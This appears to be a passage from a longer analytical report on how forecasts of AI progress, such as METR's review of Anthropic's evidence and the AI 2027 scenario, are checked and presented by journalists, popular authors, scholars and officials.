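Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 also used a survey to support the claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked a large acceleration before that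 point, which METR later found in the autumn.

### How outsiders could check

Some tests don't require access to AI companies' internal data. METR's *Notes* describe studies of whether people are discovering security flaws, mathematical results and better algorithms faster than before, and of who contributes the improvements to a public competition to train a small language model quickly. Anyone can inspect such data, but they reveal little about research on the largest models. Benchmarks can also mislead, since METR found in another study that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified.

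Companies could run METR's 2025 experiment on themselves by choosing at random which tasks their researchers do without AI. This would directly measure AI's effect on how fast they work, at least for short tasks. But every task done without AI would go more slowly, and researchers who are used to AI might refuse to take part. The experiment would also miss the main benefit that Anthropic's researchers described, which is that they now try experiments they would once have skipped.

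The share of research tasks that AI agents finish without help is better evidence than a poll, because someone can check whether a task was done. But it covers only the tasks that researchers choose to hand over. The share understates improvement if staff give agents harder work as they come to trust them, and overstates it if staff learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. Readers also can't tell whether a rise in completed tasks leads to faster progress unless the company publishes how fast its models improve.

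More evaluators would help as well. Readers now have to trust one team's interpretation of evidence that the team itself found ambiguous. If a second group saw the same private data and made its own estimate before reading METR's, any disagreement would show how much the estimates depend on judgement. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators, and McCandlish argues that more access would give them a clearer picture. He also promised that the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. Zvi wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the evidence, which would let someone other than the AI companies decide what to withhold.

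Redactions could also expire on an agreed date. A training method that would help competitors in November 2026 will probably be common knowledge two years later, so the redacted material could be released then and outsiders could check METR's interpretation of it. That would be too late to guide decisions about 2026 models, but companies and evaluators would know that someone was going to check.

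The forecasts that Anthropic showed METR offer an easier test. The company predicts how a model will perform before the model is finished, so it already makes forecasts that name an event and a date. It could give them to an outside group under seal and let the group publish them, with the results, once the model is no longer sensitive. After a few years, the public would have a scored record of how well insiders predict their own progress and could compare it with outsiders' predictions for the same models.

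## How the press, popular books and scholars treat each source

Few people will read METR's report or open the AI Futures Project's model. Most hear about a forecast from a news story, a book or a politician, after someone else has decided which details to keep. *AI 2027* is a good case because its authors published their probabilities, and journalists covered the later changes in both directions.

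### The launch of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues appealed to almost every source of authority in presenting their scenario, AI 2027. On its opening page, they cite trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes, and add that the heads of three leading AI companies expect general AI within five years. In the preface to the printed version, they admit that "much of this is guesswork" but also claim "an excellent track record in forecasting". Astral Codex Ten introduced the project through Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026, saying that a reader could mistake the essay for a slightly garbled history. Journalists who focused on Kokotajlo were following the authors' own emphasis.

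The authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, the year they considered most likely. They had stressed their uncertainty in several places, but didn't add a note about this to the opening page until November 2025.

Some of the confusion came from Kokotajlo himself. In the *New York Times* launch story, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he predicted AI systems "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". He gave no probability, but his median was 2028, so he must have thought they were slightly more likely than not to arrive later.

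The *Times* returned to the subject in May with a podcast interview, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The next day it published "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) paired the two to show how sharply coverage differed. The headlines showed that people disagreed, but not what odds either side gave.

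By the summer, some outlets were presenting the extinction ending as the forecast, although the scenario also has an ending in which companies slow down and people survive. *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025), a column in the Iowa magazine Cityview, attributed the claim in its title to a "credentialed forecast". In the description of its video *AI2027* (2025), the BBC World Service called the scenario a paper "predicting" that AI would go rogue in 2027 and cause human extinction within a decade.

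Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing and whether AI would turn against people. It then had to fill in details it considered individually improbable. For example, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story. A scenario built this way can be the team's best guess and still be very unlikely to come true as written.

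On one blog, *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) made the opposite mistake by putting "predicts" in quotation marks, as if AI 2027 only described a possibility, although its authors had stated that they aimed for predictive accuracy.

### The "delay" of January 2026

The group published its new model at the end of December 2025, and within days newspapers reported that the end of the world had been postponed. The *Guardian*'s story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer". A Croatian version, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, claimed in its headline that he had warned the world would end by 2027. The article itself correctly placed the extinction in 2030, in one version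 of the scenario, and noted that the authors had called 2027 the most likely year, not the only one.

The forecasts really had moved. The AI Futures Project gives these medians for the arrival of general AI:

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

If each April figure refers to the middle of the year, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. Several newspapers instead compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median, which made Kokotajlo's change look a year longer than it was. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's new median would give a delay of more than seven years.

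The *Independent*'s *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's dates "were longer than 2027 when we published", but then mistakenly compared 2027 with the new model's dates. The group complained that the *Independent* and three other papers had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when the site was using Lifland's settings. Still, the *Independent* reported a delay of about three years, which is close to how far the medians had moved.

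The group accepted some of the blame because it had not given its old medians or its new most likely year much prominence, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings. It also regretted that the articles concentrated on when general AI would arrive. It thinks how quickly AI would then become vastly superhuman is at least as important, and whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on that speed.

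*Observer*'s *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) told business readers in April that the AI 2027 team had graded its own predictions in February and moved general AI to between 2029 and 2032. In that grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would make it later. *Observer*'s range looks closer to the medians they had given in December for an automated coder. It was also going out of date, because the group moved its forecasts to earlier dates that same month.

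### After METR's report

In November, when the group moved its forecast back into 2027, several headlines were about someone admitting a mistake. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), in Defense One, told readers that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. A Chinese report from 凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), said in its headline that a former OpenAI researcher had changed his position. In Sweden, Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quoted Lifland as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

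The Chinese article was much more careful than its headline. It gave METR's confidence interval and the wider range under other assumptions, and noted that METR had introduced its 80% estimate of AI's contribution with "We guess". It also reported that Anthropic had removed supporting evidence. But according to its summary line, the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved five months earlier, whereas Lifland and colleagues had written that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by more than five months, from a 50% chance before 2029 to a probable arrival in 2027.

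The group's headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", was bolder than its forecast, which gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, quoted the range accurately but then summed it up as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". His objection doesn't depend on that summary. He argues that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report is no evidence that an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every field, which might require data from outside AI research. Zvi worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

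Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with alarming quotations from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. It soon adds that Christiano's six-month warning is an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, and that the community is small, with Cotra and Christiano married to each other. It reports the redactions, and that one of the METR report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. It also compares the report with OpenAI's richer data, which showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The article is better than most because it shows why the frightened people might be right and what evidence would count against them.

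The podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gave the clearest statement of the disagreement. Patel asked Kokotajlo and Erdil how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. If it happens, Erdil's Brier score will be about 0.64 and Kokotajlo's below 0.25; if it doesn't, Erdil's will be about 0.04 and Kokotajlo's above 0.25. Patel nevertheless ends the introduction by saying that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year".

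### Whom journalists quote

Many people believe that popular accounts focus on personalities and academic ones on methods, and some counts support the part about the press. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, Reuters Institute, 2018) examined 760 British news articles about AI from the first eight months of 2018. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. However, the study predates ChatGPT and covered AI news in general, and it did not count how often a forecast rested on a survey, a trend or a hunch.

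Lists of famous people's estimates are easy to find in stories about the risk of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives odds from 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy to about 20% for Musk and 10–25% for Amodei. The article warns that some of these people mean extinction and others a loss of control, so their numbers are not directly comparable. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the odds at 10–20%, telling CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

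Specialist outlets do this too. The introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, lists his inventions and government posts, and the host calls him "one of the most calibrated and thoughtful people I've ever met". Calibration can be measured, but the host, who has followed his work for a decade, uses the word as a compliment. The introduction undersells the lectures, which contain a great deal of evidence.

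Other popular pieces do pay attention to methods. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, keeps METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and tells listeners that they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores different groups' forecasts for the past 18 months. He finds that superforecasters underestimated AI most and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18. He says his own forecasts were also too slow. Asterisk's earlier essay *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a survey of AI researchers with what had happened since and found that the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late.

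News stories that cite expert surveys can still be wrong. Gizmodo used the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to answer technology executives' claims, and reported that experts gave rapid progress "only a 23% chance", repeating the institute's original misreading of its own question. Discover's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human* cites a 2018 journal article for experts' views on when an "AI singularity" will arrive, but the main dates from surveys in this field are for machines that can do human work.

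### Grounds for confidence in popular books

Kurzweil, Bostrom and Mustafa Suleyman have each written a bestseller about advanced AI, but they ask for readers' trust on different grounds. Kurzweil relies on his graphs and his record. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the forecast dates of 2029 and 2045 that he had given two decades earlier. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter complained in a 2007 interview with *American Scientist* that Kurzweil's books mixed good ideas and rubbish so thoroughly that the two were hard to separate.

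Bostrom is far more hesitant in *Superintelligence* (2014). He warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong. He also cautions that the surveys behind his mid-century date used small samples and collected unreliable opinions, and he draws only what he calls a weak conclusion from them. Most of the book is about what would follow if such a machine existed, and there he relies on argument.

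Few of those hedges reached the wider public. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Academic reviewers examined the book's premises. In the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized Bostrom's assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that can increase without limit. This criticism applies to the intelligence explosion itself, so better survey data would not answer it.

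In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, argues from history that useful technologies become cheap and spread. He considers it a distraction to debate when a singularity will come. He proposes watching for a nearer milestone, an AI system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business. This is much easier to check than superintelligence, but a system that can do it might not be any good at AI research. Bill Gates called the book his favourite on AI, but he was not a disinterested reviewer, since Suleyman was by then running the AI division of Microsoft, which Gates co-founded.

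Popular authors can also make forecasts without a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they say the timing is hard to call and that they don't pretend to be able to. They compare themselves to Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear chain reactions but could not have known when someone would produce one. They point out that the Metaculus date for general AI fell from 2049 to 2037 in one year, and to 2033 the next. Yudkowsky is as much a visionary as Kurzweil, but this argument sets no deadline, so it can't be discredited by missing one, though it also can't gain credit for meeting one.

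### What scholars count as evidence

*Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), edited by Amnon Eden and three colleagues, presents the subject mainly as a debate, with critical commentaries printed alongside the essays. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon defend the idea of an intelligence explosion in one chapter, while Modis argues in another that the singularity cannot happen. This format shows disagreement, which newspaper profiles rarely do, but a reader can finish the book without finding a forecast to check against events.

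Contributors to the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* more often start from data. Modis published his milestone curves there in 2002, and in 2011 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published a survey of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. Although the survey was peer reviewed, 21 enthusiasts are not a good sample of the field.

The weakest evidence in mathematical form appears in *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures* (2020), a volume edited by Andrey Korotayev and David LePoire. Korotayev took Kurzweil's list of milestones and a separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov, and found that both closely fit the curve

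rate of change = *C* / (*t*\* − *t*)

where *t* is the date and *C* is a constant. The rate doubles each time the remaining time halves, and becomes infinite at *t*\*. The best fit for *t*\* was 2029 for Kurzweil's list and 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev does not expect anything infinite to happen. He interprets the date as roughly the point at which change stops accelerating and begins to slow.

The lists alone could produce two nearly identical dates, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. A historian might pick events from about 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, because recent events are easier to remember and seem more important. The gaps between those events shrink in proportion to the time left before the present, which is exactly this curve, with *t*\* close to the historian's own lifetime. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world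 population, using far better data, which put *t*\* at 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the forecast failed.

This chapter is also the best example of scholars paying attention to personalities. Its method is explicit and anyone can repeat it, but its data come from Kurzweil's book.

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is closer to what a government needs. It compares surveys, prediction markets, trends and models, and ranks them by robustness instead of choosing one. Language models did the primary drafting, so anyone who trusts the review because of RAND's name is trusting the researchers who directed and checked the work. They missed a mistake about whether a survey question included AI adoption, but the review is still useful.

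### Forecasts in official hands

In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters that the scientists and experts who developed AI had declared it an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. He was referring to warnings that many leading researchers had signed, but he made a divided field sound unanimous. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed the best-known statement, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, rejected it. Axios quotes LeCun as calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

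In September 2023, the Carnegie Endowment argued that leaders did not seem to appreciate how many questionable assumptions theories of superintelligence rest on. One was that more data and computing power would keep producing better systems, despite machine learning's long history of trends that soon ended. The warning about extrapolating from trends was fair, though this trend has lasted much longer than the warning suggested it might.

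The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. It gives a reason for each possibility, so an official can watch for signs of it. But an official with a limited budget cannot tell from the list which outcome to prepare for first.

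Politicians also read the forecasts directly. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) described *AI 2027* as an essay that Vice President JD Vance had read. His reading it shows that the scenario reached someone with the power to act on it, but doesn't make the scenario more likely to come true.
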